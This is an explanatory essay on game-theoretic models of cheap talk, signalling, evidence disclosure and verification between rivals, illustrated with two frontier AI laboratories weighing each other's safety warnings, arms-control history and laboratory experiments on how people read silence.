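# When rivals can check the evidence themselves: how verification changes what competitors claim, prove and withhold

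## Claims, evidence and checks between rivals

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies what one party can learn from another when the two want different things. (Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.) One party, the sender, knows something and makes a claim about it, and the other, the receiver, decides how to act on the claim. For example, a dealer describes a used car to a buyer, a company reports its earnings to investors, or a government tells another government how many missiles it has. The receiver usually has reason to doubt the claim, and what the sender chooses to say depends largely on whether the receiver can check it.

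Doubt is greatest between rivals, where the receiver of a claim gains partly at the sender's expense. Suppose laboratories A and B both build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A tells B that a certain line of research is dangerous and that both should slow down. B suspects a trick, because if it slows down, A may keep a lead that B could have closed. But the danger may be real, and an accident could hurt them both.

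AI laboratories do suspect each other of using safety warnings as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while helping defenders patch the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

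### Why A's word alone tells B nothing

Suppose B puts the chance of danger at 20% before it hears from A, and will slow down only if its estimate reaches 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, how far A's warning should move that estimate depends on how much more likely the warning is when the danger is real than when it isn't.

Suppose there are 100 situations like this one, 20 of them dangerous and 80 safe. If A warned in all 20 dangerous cases and in only 8 of the safe ones, 20 of its 28 warnings would be true. A warning would then raise B's estimate of the danger to 71%, and B would slow down. But A wants B to slow down in every case, in the dangerous ones because it fears the accident and in the safe ones because it wants the lead. Once A sees that warnings work, it will also warn in the other 72 safe cases. Only 20 of its 100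 warnings will then be true, and B's estimate will return to 20%.

Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own conduct, and the receiver's beliefs match what the sender does. The mostly honest pattern is not an equilibrium, but the one in which A always warns and B ignores the warnings is.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) gives the general argument for cases where the receiver faces a yes-or-no decision. If the sender strictly prefers the same answer whatever the truth, the receiver must respond the same way to every message. Otherwise, the sender would always choose the message most likely to get that answer. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) extends the argument to decisions with more than two possible actions, as long as every kind of sender ranks the actions in the same order.

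This problem can arise even when A is honest, has good evidence and is badly frightened. A laboratory with nothing to fear would use the same words, so B carries on, and both of them suffer in the 20 dangerous cases.

Economists call a message like A's cheap talk, meaning a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the receiver cannot check. Such a claim can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, whose ability is equally likely to be high or low. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the hard job when it is low, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the hard job pays enough that she wants it either way, Rayco learns nothing from her claim. It then has only the 50-50 odds to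 go on and gives her the easy job whatever her ability. When her ability is high, this leaves both her and Rayco worse off, even though she would have told the truth.

Between these extremes, talk carries some information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender with a moderate bias can credibly report a rough range but not an exact value, and that the report is more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a version simple enough to work by hand. The danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. B wants to match its level of caution to the danger, while A always wants B to be 0.1 more cautious than that. A can then credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and B responds with caution of 0.65 or 0.15. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A wants caution of 0.4,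 which is equally far from both responses, so A has no reason to shade its report. If A's bias reaches 0.25, A can't credibly convey anything about the danger.

How bad things are for A and B therefore depends on what A wants when the research is safe. A has a reason to report honestly that it is safe if A would benefit from B's results, for example because B publishes everything, but not if A only wants B out of the way. Even then, A might credibly say which of two projects is more dangerous, provided it gains equally from a slowdown in either. Wolitzky's notes give a similar example, in which a seller truthfully tells a buyer which of two goods is better, though Wolitzky also questions how robust such equilibria are when the sender slightly prefers one message.

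### Signals, evidence and checks

A can try to back its words with an action. A costly signal is an action that the receiver believes because a sender of another kind would not find it worth the cost. The classic example is in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education costs the less productive workers 1 per unit and the more productive ones half that. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker nets 1.25 if she studies and 1 if she doesn't, so she studies. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 by studying, so she doesn't. The employer is therefore right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though education in this example teaches workers nothing. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal must cost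 more to those who lack the quality, because even an expensive signal would not distinguish them if everyone found it equally worthwhile.

A's obvious signal is to stop its own work on the dangerous line. Suppose B's slowdown is worth 3 to A whether or not the line is dangerous. By stopping, A loses 5 if the line is safe and promising, but only 1 if it is dangerous and A would soon have had to drop it anyway, so only a sincere A will stop. Even small differences in these losses can help. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), which models two adversaries, finds that free messages convey nothing when every kind of sender wants the other side to cooperate, but proves that an arbitrarily small difference in what senders lose by sending messages restores part of the information. The signal is weaker if A might have lost interest in the line for its own reasons, because it would then lose little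 by stopping even if there were no danger. B also has to be able to see that A has really stopped.

Reputation has a similar effect, because a lie hurts the liar later. Spence notes that reputation matters for those who return to the market often, which job seekers do not. Laboratories do, so A can seldom lie without consequence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without consequence and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. But reputation is a weak guarantee when one false warning could win A a decisive lead and B might need years to expose it.

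A sender can show hard evidence only if certain facts are true, so hard evidence does not depend on the sender's motives in this way. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives each type of sender its own set of things it can show, and showing one of them proves that the sender belongs to a type that has it. Playing a sonata proves that someone can play the piano, but banging on the keys proves nothing, since a good pianist can do that too. Lipman (2023), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, illustrates the same asymmetry with money. A person with $20 can prove that he has at least $10 by putting $10 on the table, but can never prove that he has no more hidden. Similarly, A can show B the records of an experiment that went wrong, and if the records are genuine B must accept that it happened, but A cannot so easily prove that it did not run nine other experiments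 in which nothing went wrong.

Verification, or a check, is any step by which the receiver learns whether a claim is true without relying on the sender's word. Ben-Porath and his co-authors describe it as "reversing the property rights over evidence", because the receiver can now obtain evidence without the sender's consent, usually by spending some of its own resources. The receiver can believe the result because it knows how the evidence was obtained. Ball and Gao show that the ability to check even one part of a claim can give cheap talk influence again. In arms control, the word has a narrower meaning. A United Nations overview calls verification "an agreed process of collecting and assessing data" to judge whether a state is complying with a treaty. That kind of check needs the other side's cooperation, while a satellite photograph or a repeated experiment does not.

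"Verifiable" can mean that the sender can prove the claim or that the receiver can check it alone. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) uses a separate laboratory game for each meaning. In some job interviews the candidate picks which skills to demonstrate, and in others the employer picks which skills to test. The difference matters because whoever controls the evidence also controls what stays hidden. A sender will show its best material, though a receiver may read its silence about the rest as bad news, a process economists call unravelling. A receiver who does the checking can go straight to the doubtful parts, but has to spend resources on the search and may look in the wrong place.

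### Facts that both sides can study

Whether B can check a claim alone depends largely on what the claim is about. A shared fact is a fact about the world that each side can investigate by its own means. A private fact concerns the sender's own affairs, and the receiver can check it only with access to the sender or by spying. When a car dealer says a certain model has a reliable gearbox, the gearbox's reliability is a shared fact, because the buyer can look up repair records or ask other owners. The price the dealer paid for the car is a private fact.

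Whether a particular rocket fuel tends to explode in storage is a shared fact among rival armies, because each side has chemists who can test it. The number of rockets each side has is private. In 1959 the Soviet Union was saying that it had begun to mass-produce intercontinental ballistic missiles, and it had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. An internal CIA history (1975) records that American analysts nevertheless accepted the claim as fact, in a January memorandum for the White House and again in a paper that June. Then new information came in, and American reconnaissance satellites made it possible to count launchers. In September 1961 an intelligence estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, revised the figure sharply downward, to between 10 and 25 launchers.

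The analysts did have other reasons to worry, since the Soviet Union had launched the first missile of this kind in 1957. Still, their mistake is a reminder that people don't always ignore cheap talk completely, as B does in the benchmark case. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

A's warning to B contains both shared and private facts. B can check whether a given way of training AI systems leads to misalignment (systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) by training a system that way, so that fact is shared. Whether A saw this happen last week in an unreleased model is private, and so is whether A has really slowed down.

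For the shared part, B can run its own experiment and learn what it could not learn from A's words. Suppose the experiment detects the danger 90% of the time when it is real and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. In the 100 situations from before, it comes out positive in 18 of the 20 dangerous cases and in 8 of the 80 safe ones. B can estimate the chance of danger from these counts, regardless of what A wants. After a positive result, the estimate is 18 out of 26, or 69%, and B slows down for its own reasons. After a negative result, it is 2 out of 74, or under 3%.

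However, B can't always check a shared fact. If the danger appears only in systems more advanced than B's, B could study it in principle, but for now it depends on A almost as much as it would for a private fact. B may also be unable to check the claim without building the kind of system A is warning about.

### What rivalry adds

Unlike most employers who learn that an applicant is able, a laboratory that sees a rival's evidence may respond by competing harder with that rival. In Ding's model of two laboratories, A can publish proof of a danger, and B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. The proof makes rushing look riskier to B. But dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so the proof also suggests that A may be ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. B may therefore speed up even if it fully believes the warning.

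The common danger, by contrast, gives a sincere A its reason to say anything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the hazard that their speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff, the critical period of AI development, in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The number of months depends on the calibration, but the incentive is clear enough. If A believes in the danger, it needs B to believe in it too, because slowing down alone won't protect A.

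Evidence that would convince B, or the access B would need to check it, may also reveal how A's systems work and how far along they are, so A cannot settle the matter just by proving as much as possible. Revealing this does A little harm when the receiver is a regulator who keeps secrets, but it could do great harm when the receiver is B.

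## Evidence the sender chooses to show, and what silence means

A used-car dealer has a genuine inspection report that values a car at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, and he can choose whether to show it to a buyer. Before seeing anything, the buyer thinks the four values are equally likely, and she pays whatever she expects the car to be worth. In the simplest version of the theory, a dealer with a bad report can't pass for average by hiding it, because the buyer can work out what a silent dealer must be hiding.

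Suppose at first no dealer shows a report. The buyer then pays 2.5 for every car, the average of the four values. Dealers with a 3 or a 4 would get more by showing their reports, so they show them. That leaves only 1s and 2s among the silent dealers, so the buyer will now pay a silent dealer only 1.5. A dealer with a 2 then also does better by showing his report. Only dealers with a 1 stay silent, and the buyer pays them 1, which is what they would get if they showed their reports.

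Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out general versions of this unravelling argument. Ben-Porath and colleagues give a short proof that the receiver must learn the truth in every equilibrium. The dealer with a 4 can always get 4 by showing his report, so he must get 4 in any equilibrium. No other dealer can then behave exactly as he does, whether by staying silent or by making a vague statement, because the buyer would be paying 4 for cars worth less than that on average. So the buyer never mistakes a 3 for a 4. The same reasoning then applies to the dealer with a 3, the best of those left, and after him to the dealer with a 2.

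The buyer assumes the lowest value consistent with whatever the seller has shown, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Grossman gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller can't lie on the label but can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, she should conclude that the box is empty. She can reach these conclusions without any experience of this seller, and even if no other seller is competing. She only has to know that the seller has counted the apples and wants her to think there are many.

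A sender's bias therefore does less harm here than it does with cheap talk. Laboratory B can learn a lot from its rival A's silence, because B knows which results A would have wanted to show. If A warns of a danger but produces no experiment, a sceptical B concludes that A's experiments found as little danger as possible. If A tries to convince a regulator that its system is safe but produces no test results, a sceptical regulator concludes that the tests went as badly as possible.

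### What the argument needs

Unravelling requires that the sender can't fake the evidence and that showing it costs nothing. The receiver must also know that the sender has it, have time to study all of it, and respond a little more favourably to every improvement in the news.

A receiver who can only say yes or no can't respond in this gradual way. Suppose the buyer must take or leave the car at a fixed price of 2. An average car is worth 2.5 to her, so if every dealer stays silent, she will buy. A dealer whose car is worth 4 could prove that it is better than average, but he would still get only 2, so he has no reason to. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that universal silence and full disclosure are both equilibria in cases like this one. The silent equilibrium is bad for a buyer who pays 2 for a car worth 1.

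At a higher price, dealers have to prove something about their cars to sell them, but not everything. Suppose the price is 2.9 and a dealer can prove that his car is worth at least 2 without revealing its exact value, perhaps with a certificate of roadworthiness. If every dealer with a car worth 2, 3 or 4 shows only the certificate, the buyer expects a car worth 3 on average, so she buys. Dealers with a 3 or a 4 would gain nothing by proving more, and the dealer with a 2 gets 2.9 for his car.

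B's choice in the earlier example was also yes or no. B put the chance of danger at 20% and would slow down only at 50%, so A had to show it some evidence. But A had no reason to show more than it took to reach 50%. If B had started at 60%, A might have got B to slow down by saying nothing, even if A's experiments had found no danger.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to study only some of the seller's data. In equilibrium the seller reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the worst item she has seen. So if A has run ten experiments and B can study only three, A will show the three most alarming. B allows for this, but can't tell whether the other seven were nearly as alarming or found nothing.

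### When showing evidence is costly

The standard model of costly disclosure is Verrecchia's, from 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version of it. The sender knows a value x and can prove it at a cost c. If the sender stays silent, the receiver values it at the average for silent senders. There is then a cutoff T at which the sender doesn't mind whether it discloses or not:

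T − c = E[x | x at most T]

A sender whose value is exactly at the cutoff T gets the same from disclosing as from staying silent. Disclosing gives it T minus the disclosure cost c, and silence gives it the average value of all senders at or below T. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, senders below 0.2 stay silent and the receiver values them at 0.1. A sender with a value of 0.15 prefers to stay silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

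Smith points out that senders in this model would prefer to commit to never disclosing. The receiver's estimates are right on average, so the average sender is valued at 0.5 whether anyone discloses or not. When disclosure costs 0.1, four-fifths of senders pay it, which leaves the average sender with 0.42. Each pays because the receiver would otherwise group it with worse senders.

The cost could be the expense of producing the evidence or getting it certified. In Verrecchia's model it is a "proprietary cost", which Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, represents as a reduction in the firm's final value. A firm might lose value this way because competitors can use what it reveals. Smith gives examples of firms that blank out parts of the contracts they file with the American securities regulator, and of managers who decline to give amounts, places and dates when investors ask. Everyone knows these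 firms have the information, so their silence is more likely due to cost than to ignorance.

A fixed cost doesn't capture the harm from informing rivals, though, because that harm depends on the news. A firm that has made a technical advance its competitors can't copy may want both them and its investors to know, because the news discourages competition. But good news can also attract competitors, such as strong demand for a product that anyone could make. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a firm wants to impress investors but also to keep a potential competitor out of its market. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm discloses everything. If the competitor's decision depends on what the firm reveals, the firm may withhold good news. In another 1990 model, by Wagenhofer, the firm discloses only moderate values in some equilibria. Investors and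 competitors then can't assume the worst about a silent firm, because it may be doing either very badly or very well.

### Doubt about whether the sender has anything to show

Milgrom notes that his result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Usually she can't. The dealer may say he never had the car inspected, and he may be telling the truth.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the managers have a forecast, so managers with a bad one can pass for managers who have none.

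Suppose the value v is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The sender has proof of v with probability q. Otherwise it has no evidence, and no way to prove that it has none. Let v* be the receiver's estimate of v when the sender is silent. A sender with proof will show it if v is above v* and hide it if v is below. The silent senders are therefore those with no evidence and those whose evidence is worse than v*. The receiver's estimate is correct only if it equals the average over both groups:

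v* = E[v | no evidence, or v at most v*]

A share 1 − q of all senders have no evidence, and their average value is 1/2. A share qv* have evidence and hide it, and their average value is v*/2. So

v* = [(1 − q)/2 + q(v*)²/2] / [(1 − q) + qv*]

Multiplying out gives q(v*)² + 2(1 − q)v* − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

v* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

When q is 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.414. Among 1,000 senders, 500 have no evidence, and their values average 0.5. Of the other 500, about 207 have values below the cutoff, averaging 0.207. The average over all 707 silent senders is about 0.414, which matches the cutoff, as it should.

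Ben-Porath and colleagues note that there is always exactly one such cutoff, however the values are distributed. This is because, as the cutoff rises from zero, the senders who newly fall silent are at first worse than the average silent sender, so they lower that average until the cutoff meets it. Beyond that point, the newly silent senders are better than average and raise it, but too slowly for it to equal the cutoff again.

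| Chance that the sender has evidence (q) | Cutoff below which it hides the evidence (v*) | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Because the values are spread evenly, the cutoff is also the share of senders with evidence who hide it. That share falls from 41% to 9% as the receiver becomes surer that the evidence exists, even though the receiver hasn't checked what it shows. So B could get A to disclose more by learning which experiments A has run. A public register that listed experiments without their results would give B this information, and a former employee might too. A could still withhold a result, but it could no longer pretend that it hadn't run the experiment. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1999) similarly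 finds that a firm being auctioned to investors withholds less when they are more likely to know whether it has received information.

Still, a little doubt about whether the sender has evidence allows a lot of withholding. Even when the receiver is 99% sure that the sender has evidence, one in eleven of the senders who have it can gain by hiding it. That share falls to about 3% only when the receiver is 99.9% sure.

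Senders who really have nothing to show are worse off as q rises. Their average value is 0.5, but the receiver treats them as worth 0.41 when q is 0.5 and only 0.09 when q is 0.99. If evidence is cheap to get, they have a good reason to get it. But Matthews and Postlewaite argued in 1985 that a seller may also choose not to test a product, so that nobody can later demand the results. A register of experiments would be less useful if it led A to stop running experiments that might give unwelcome results.

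A sender can have other innocent reasons for silence. Smith mentions managers who don't care about the share price, and managers who have information but no credible way to convey it. Either possibility has the same effect in the model as having no evidence. A laboratory with a policy of keeping all its research secret has an excuse of this kind, so its rivals can conclude little from its silence about any one experiment.

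Silence becomes stronger evidence of failure as time passes. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Shin in which a firm runs several projects, and the manager may receive proof of each one's success or failure at any date. The manager announces successes at once and never announces failures. Suppose a project has an even chance of success, and each month there is an even chance that proof arrives. After one month of silence, investors should put the chance of success at 1 in 3, and after three months at 1 in 9. A late announcement of success therefore raises the share price more than an early one, because investors had come to think success was unlikely.

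### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, published in a journal in 2021, tested whether people draw these conclusions. They had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play 45 rounds of a game at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired the players anonymously and drew a whole number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with every number equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, and could guess in half steps. Receivers earned more for a closer guess and senders earned more for a higher one, and both knew this.

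Reporting was free, and receivers knew that every sender had a number to report, so neither the costs in Verrecchia's model nor the doubt in Dye's could explain any silence. In theory, senders should have reported every number from 2 up, and receivers should have guessed 1 whenever a sender said nothing.

Jin and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In one, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback. In another, the computer randomly reassigned roles each round, again without feedback. In the third, roles also changed, and after each round players learned the true number, the guess and their own payoff.

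| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
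| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders with high numbers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, but more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent when there was no feedback. Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing below the 3 they would have guessed if they had drawn no conclusion from it. Without feedback, their guesses were still about half a point too high on average.

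Given those guesses, a sender with a 2 was right to stay silent, because receivers guessed about 2.25 when they saw no report. The senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked them at the end what receivers had guessed after silence, the fixed-role senders' average answer was 2.27, almost exactly right. Receivers were worse at judging senders. In the version with changing roles and no feedback, players thought that senders with a 2 had reported it about 28% of the time, when the true figure was 43%, even though they had been senders themselves in about half the rounds. They therefore overestimated how many of the silent senders had a 2.

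Higher stakes made little difference to receivers' guesses. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still missed the best guess by about 14% of the range, compared with 16% before. Receivers also made the same mistake with ten numbers instead of five. After silence, they guessed 3.4 on average, while the true average was 2.6.

Feedback after every round helped receivers guess more accurately. In the version with feedback, they guessed 2.19 after silence in the first 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.90, and 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Senders adjusted too, reporting every 3 and two-thirds of the 2s in the last five rounds. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

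General statistics did not have this effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in the changing-role versions how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Players could have used this to work out the average withheld number. Yet among those who had received no earlier feedback, the average guess did not improve, going from 2.13 to 2.17. People apparently learned from their own mistakes and not from the statistics.

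Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested two other ways to make receivers more sceptical. In their version, each sender faced two receivers for 30 rounds. Some pairs of receivers could discuss their guesses in an online chat for up to a minute. Other groups played the same game as restaurant owners deciding whether to display a hygiene rating and customers guessing it. Neither change had a significant effect on the guesses. Montero and Sheth also partly blamed senders, because those with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often.

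Outside the laboratory, Jin and colleagues cite research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo showing that films studios withhold from critics until release tend to be worse, and that audiences don't fully allow for this. But Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, and that one study found they do so more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they delay.

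The experiments support the weaker form of the theory. Senders with better evidence show it more often, receivers mark down those who show nothing, and senders withhold more when they expect to get away with it. Full unravelling needs more scepticism than most people have at first. A rival laboratory might do better than undergraduates, since it has experts and good reason to be suspicious, but it would lack the feedback that made the receivers in the experiment more sceptical. If A says nothing about a line of research, B may not find out what A knew for years, or ever.

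## Checks the receiver makes, and how much exaggeration they leave

Laboratory B doesn't have to rely on what A chooses to show if it can repeat A's experiment. But repeating an experiment takes money and staff, so B would rather not check every warning, and A knows this. How often A exaggerates then depends on how often B checks, and vice versa. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

### How often to lie and how often to check

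Suppose half of A's experiments find a real danger, and A warns B whenever one does. When an experiment finds nothing, A can either say so, which brings A neither gain nor loss, or give a false warning. A gains G if B believes the false warning and slows down, but loses L if B checks and exposes it, perhaps because nobody trusts A for a while. B loses c by checking, which always reveals the truth, and D by believing a false warning.

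If B never checked, A would always lie, so B would do better to check everything. But if B checked everything, A would stop lying, and B would be wasting its money. In equilibrium, A lies some of the time and B checks some of the time.

Let p be the chance that B checks a warning. A lie brings A (1 − p)G − pL on average. If this were above zero A would always lie, and if it were below zero A never would. A is willing to mix only if it equals zero:

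(1 − p)G = pL, so p = G/(G + L)

Let f be the share of warnings that are false. Believing a warning without a check costs B fD on average, and checking costs c. B is willing to mix only if these are equal:

fD = c, so f = c/D

Now let G be 4, L be 6, D be 10 and c be 1. B checks 40% of warnings, and 10% of warnings are false. Out of 180 experiments, 90 find a danger and lead to true warnings. A also gives false warnings in 10 of the 90 cases where it found nothing, or about 11%. B checks 40 of the 100 warnings and catches 4 of the 10 false ones. The checks cost B 40 and save it four losses of 10, so B breaks even.

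Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, which has some odd consequences:

| Cost of a check to B (c) | Loss to a caught liar (L) | Warnings B checks | How often A lies when it found nothing | Warnings that are false and that B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 40% | 11% | 6% |
| 1 | 16 | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 40% | 2% | 1% |

Raising the penalty from 6 to 16 doesn't reduce lying. It would if B kept checking 40% of warnings. But if A lied less, checking would no longer be worthwhile for B, so B would check less often until lying was worthwhile for A again. B ends up believing more false warnings but is no worse off, because it saves as much on checks as it loses by believing them.

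Easier checks reduce lying. If c fell to 0.2 and A went on lying at the old rate, B would check everything, so A has to lie less. This helps rivals, who often have no court to punish a liar but may be able to make checking easier. Easier checks can also lead A to show less evidence of its own, however, and some penalty for lying is still necessary. If A lost nothing when B caught it, B would have to check every warning, and A might lie as often as it liked, since lying would leave it no worse off than telling the truth.

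B can base its decision to check on private reasons instead of a coin toss, as long as A can't predict when B will check. For example, B might check whenever its engineers have a free week. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that behaviour that looks random can come from people making definite choices for small private reasons, a result that Barton (2022) discusses in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*.

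The equilibrium exists only if a check would save B more than it costs when A lies at every opportunity. Half of A's warnings would then be false, so a check would save B 5 on average. If a check costs more than 5, B won't make any, and A's warnings are cheap talk again. B will also skip checks if A's experiments find real dangers often enough. If 95% of them did, at most 5% of warnings could be false. With checks costing 1, B would then believe every warning, and A would lie whenever it found nothing.

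A true warning must also be worth enough to B for B to listen to A. Suppose heeding one is worth 10, because B avoids an accident. If each check lowers B's payoff by 1, a warning is worth 8 to B on average, whether or not B checks it. If heeding a true warning were worth only 1, B would do better to ignore A altogether.

### Promising to check

B would do better if it could commit in advance to checking slightly more than 40% of warnings. Lying would then lose A money on average, so A would give only the 90 true warnings. B would gain 900 from them and spend about 36 on checks, leaving about 864. Without the commitment, B still gains 900 from true warnings, but it spends 40 on checks and loses 60 to the lies it misses, leaving 800.

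Heavier penalties also become useful when B promises how often it will check. If a caught liar loses 16, B need only promise to check 20% of warnings, and it gets 882. Without a promise, B gets 800 whatever the penalty.

Once A has stopped lying, B has no reason to keep its promise, because every check confirms something B already believed and B would save money by skipping it. But if A expects B to skip checks, it will start lying again. B therefore needs a way to commit itself to checking, such as a contract with an auditor who works to a fixed schedule. It could also hire checkers in advance. That doesn't force B to use them, but if it has already paid their salaries, one more check costs it very little.

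Economists have studied promises to check since Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, an investor can pay to find out how well a business has done, and the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects the books only if the borrower says it can't pay.

Contracts like Townsend's depend on payments between the two sides. Ben-Porath and colleagues' 2014 model covers a case without payments, in which a dean has one job to give to any of several departments. Every department wants the job, and only the department itself knows how much good the job would do there. The dean can check a department's claim, at some expense. The best rule is to name a favoured department and set a threshold. If no other department claims a value above the threshold, the favoured one gets the job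 and the dean checks nobody. If another department does, the dean checks the department with the highest claim and gives it the job if the claim is true.

The threshold v* solves

E[v] = E[max(v, v*)] − c

where v is the value of giving the job to the favoured department and c is the cost of a check. Suppose values are spread evenly from 10 to 20 and a check costs 0.8. The average value is 15. With a threshold of 14, the average of the larger of v and 14 is 15.8, and taking off 0.8 gives 15 again, so 14 is the right threshold. If a check cost 0.2, the threshold would be 12, and the dean would hear more claims from the other departments.

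A department gains nothing by exaggerating under this rule. A claim below the threshold doesn't win it the job, and if a claim above the threshold is the highest, the dean checks it. The dean therefore checks only honest claims, which tempts her, like B, to skip the checks. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the rule fails unless the dean is committed to it. A dean can adopt a written procedure that the departments can hold her to, but a laboratory would find it harder to make that kind of promise to a rival.

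### Checking only part of a claim

Many claims have more parts than anyone can check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein studied a receiver who can check only one part. In a 2006 paper, they let the sender choose which part to show. Burdea and colleagues based their laboratory games on these two models.

In the games, the sender gets two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. In one version, a hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11. The sender reports both numbers to the receiver, truthfully or not, and the receiver accepts or rejects the hand. The receiver earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earns a point whenever the receiver accepts.

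If the receiver can't see either card, she should reject every hand, which makes her right 56% of the time because only 36 of the 81 possible hands are good. If she can look at one card, a good rule is to look at the one the sender says is higher. She accepts if that card is at least 7 and matches his claim, and the total he claims is at least 11.

A sender with an 8 and a 1 can get accepted under this rule by claiming an 8 and a 3. Twelve of the 45 bad hands contain a card of at least 7 and can be accepted this way. Three good hands are rejected because neither card is above 6. The receiver is right about the other 66 hands, or 81% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that she can't do better, even by committing to a rule in advance. In theory she does equally well if the sender chooses which card to show, because he shows his higher card and she accepts if it is at least 7.

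Commitment mattered in the checking game because each check cost B money, so B was tempted to skip checks. Here the receiver gets one free check and only has to decide how to use it. Ben-Porath and colleagues give a more general condition. Commitment adds nothing if the receiver has a best rule under which she doesn't care which reply the sender picks from those equally good for him. The checking game doesn't meet this condition, because when B checks exactly 40% of warnings, A gets the same from lying as from honesty, but B cares which A chooses.

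Burdea and colleagues ran the games with 540 students at the University of Nottingham, who each played 30 rounds with changing partners. In one condition the receiver saw no card, in another she chose which card to see, and in the third the sender chose which card to show her. They also ran an easier version in which a total of 9 made a good hand.

| Share of receivers' decisions that were right | Good hand needs 11 | Good hand needs 9 |
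|---|---|---|
| Receiver saw no card | 52% | 64% |
| Receiver chose the card | 78% | 87% |
| Sender chose the card | 77% | 83% |
| Best a receiver could do in theory with no card | 56% | 66% |
| Best a receiver could do in theory with one card | 81% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a lot, but it hardly made senders more honest. In the version that needed 11, senders with bad hands told the truth 12% of the time when the receiver saw no card, 19% when she chose the card and 20% when the sender chose it. These differences were not statistically significant.

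The size of the lies changed more. Senders with bad hands claimed a total of exactly 11, the lowest total that would suffice, 22% of the time when the receiver saw no card, 42% when she chose the card, and 35% when the sender chose. When the receiver saw one card, the sender had less room to exaggerate, so he usually told the truth about his better card and inflated the other.

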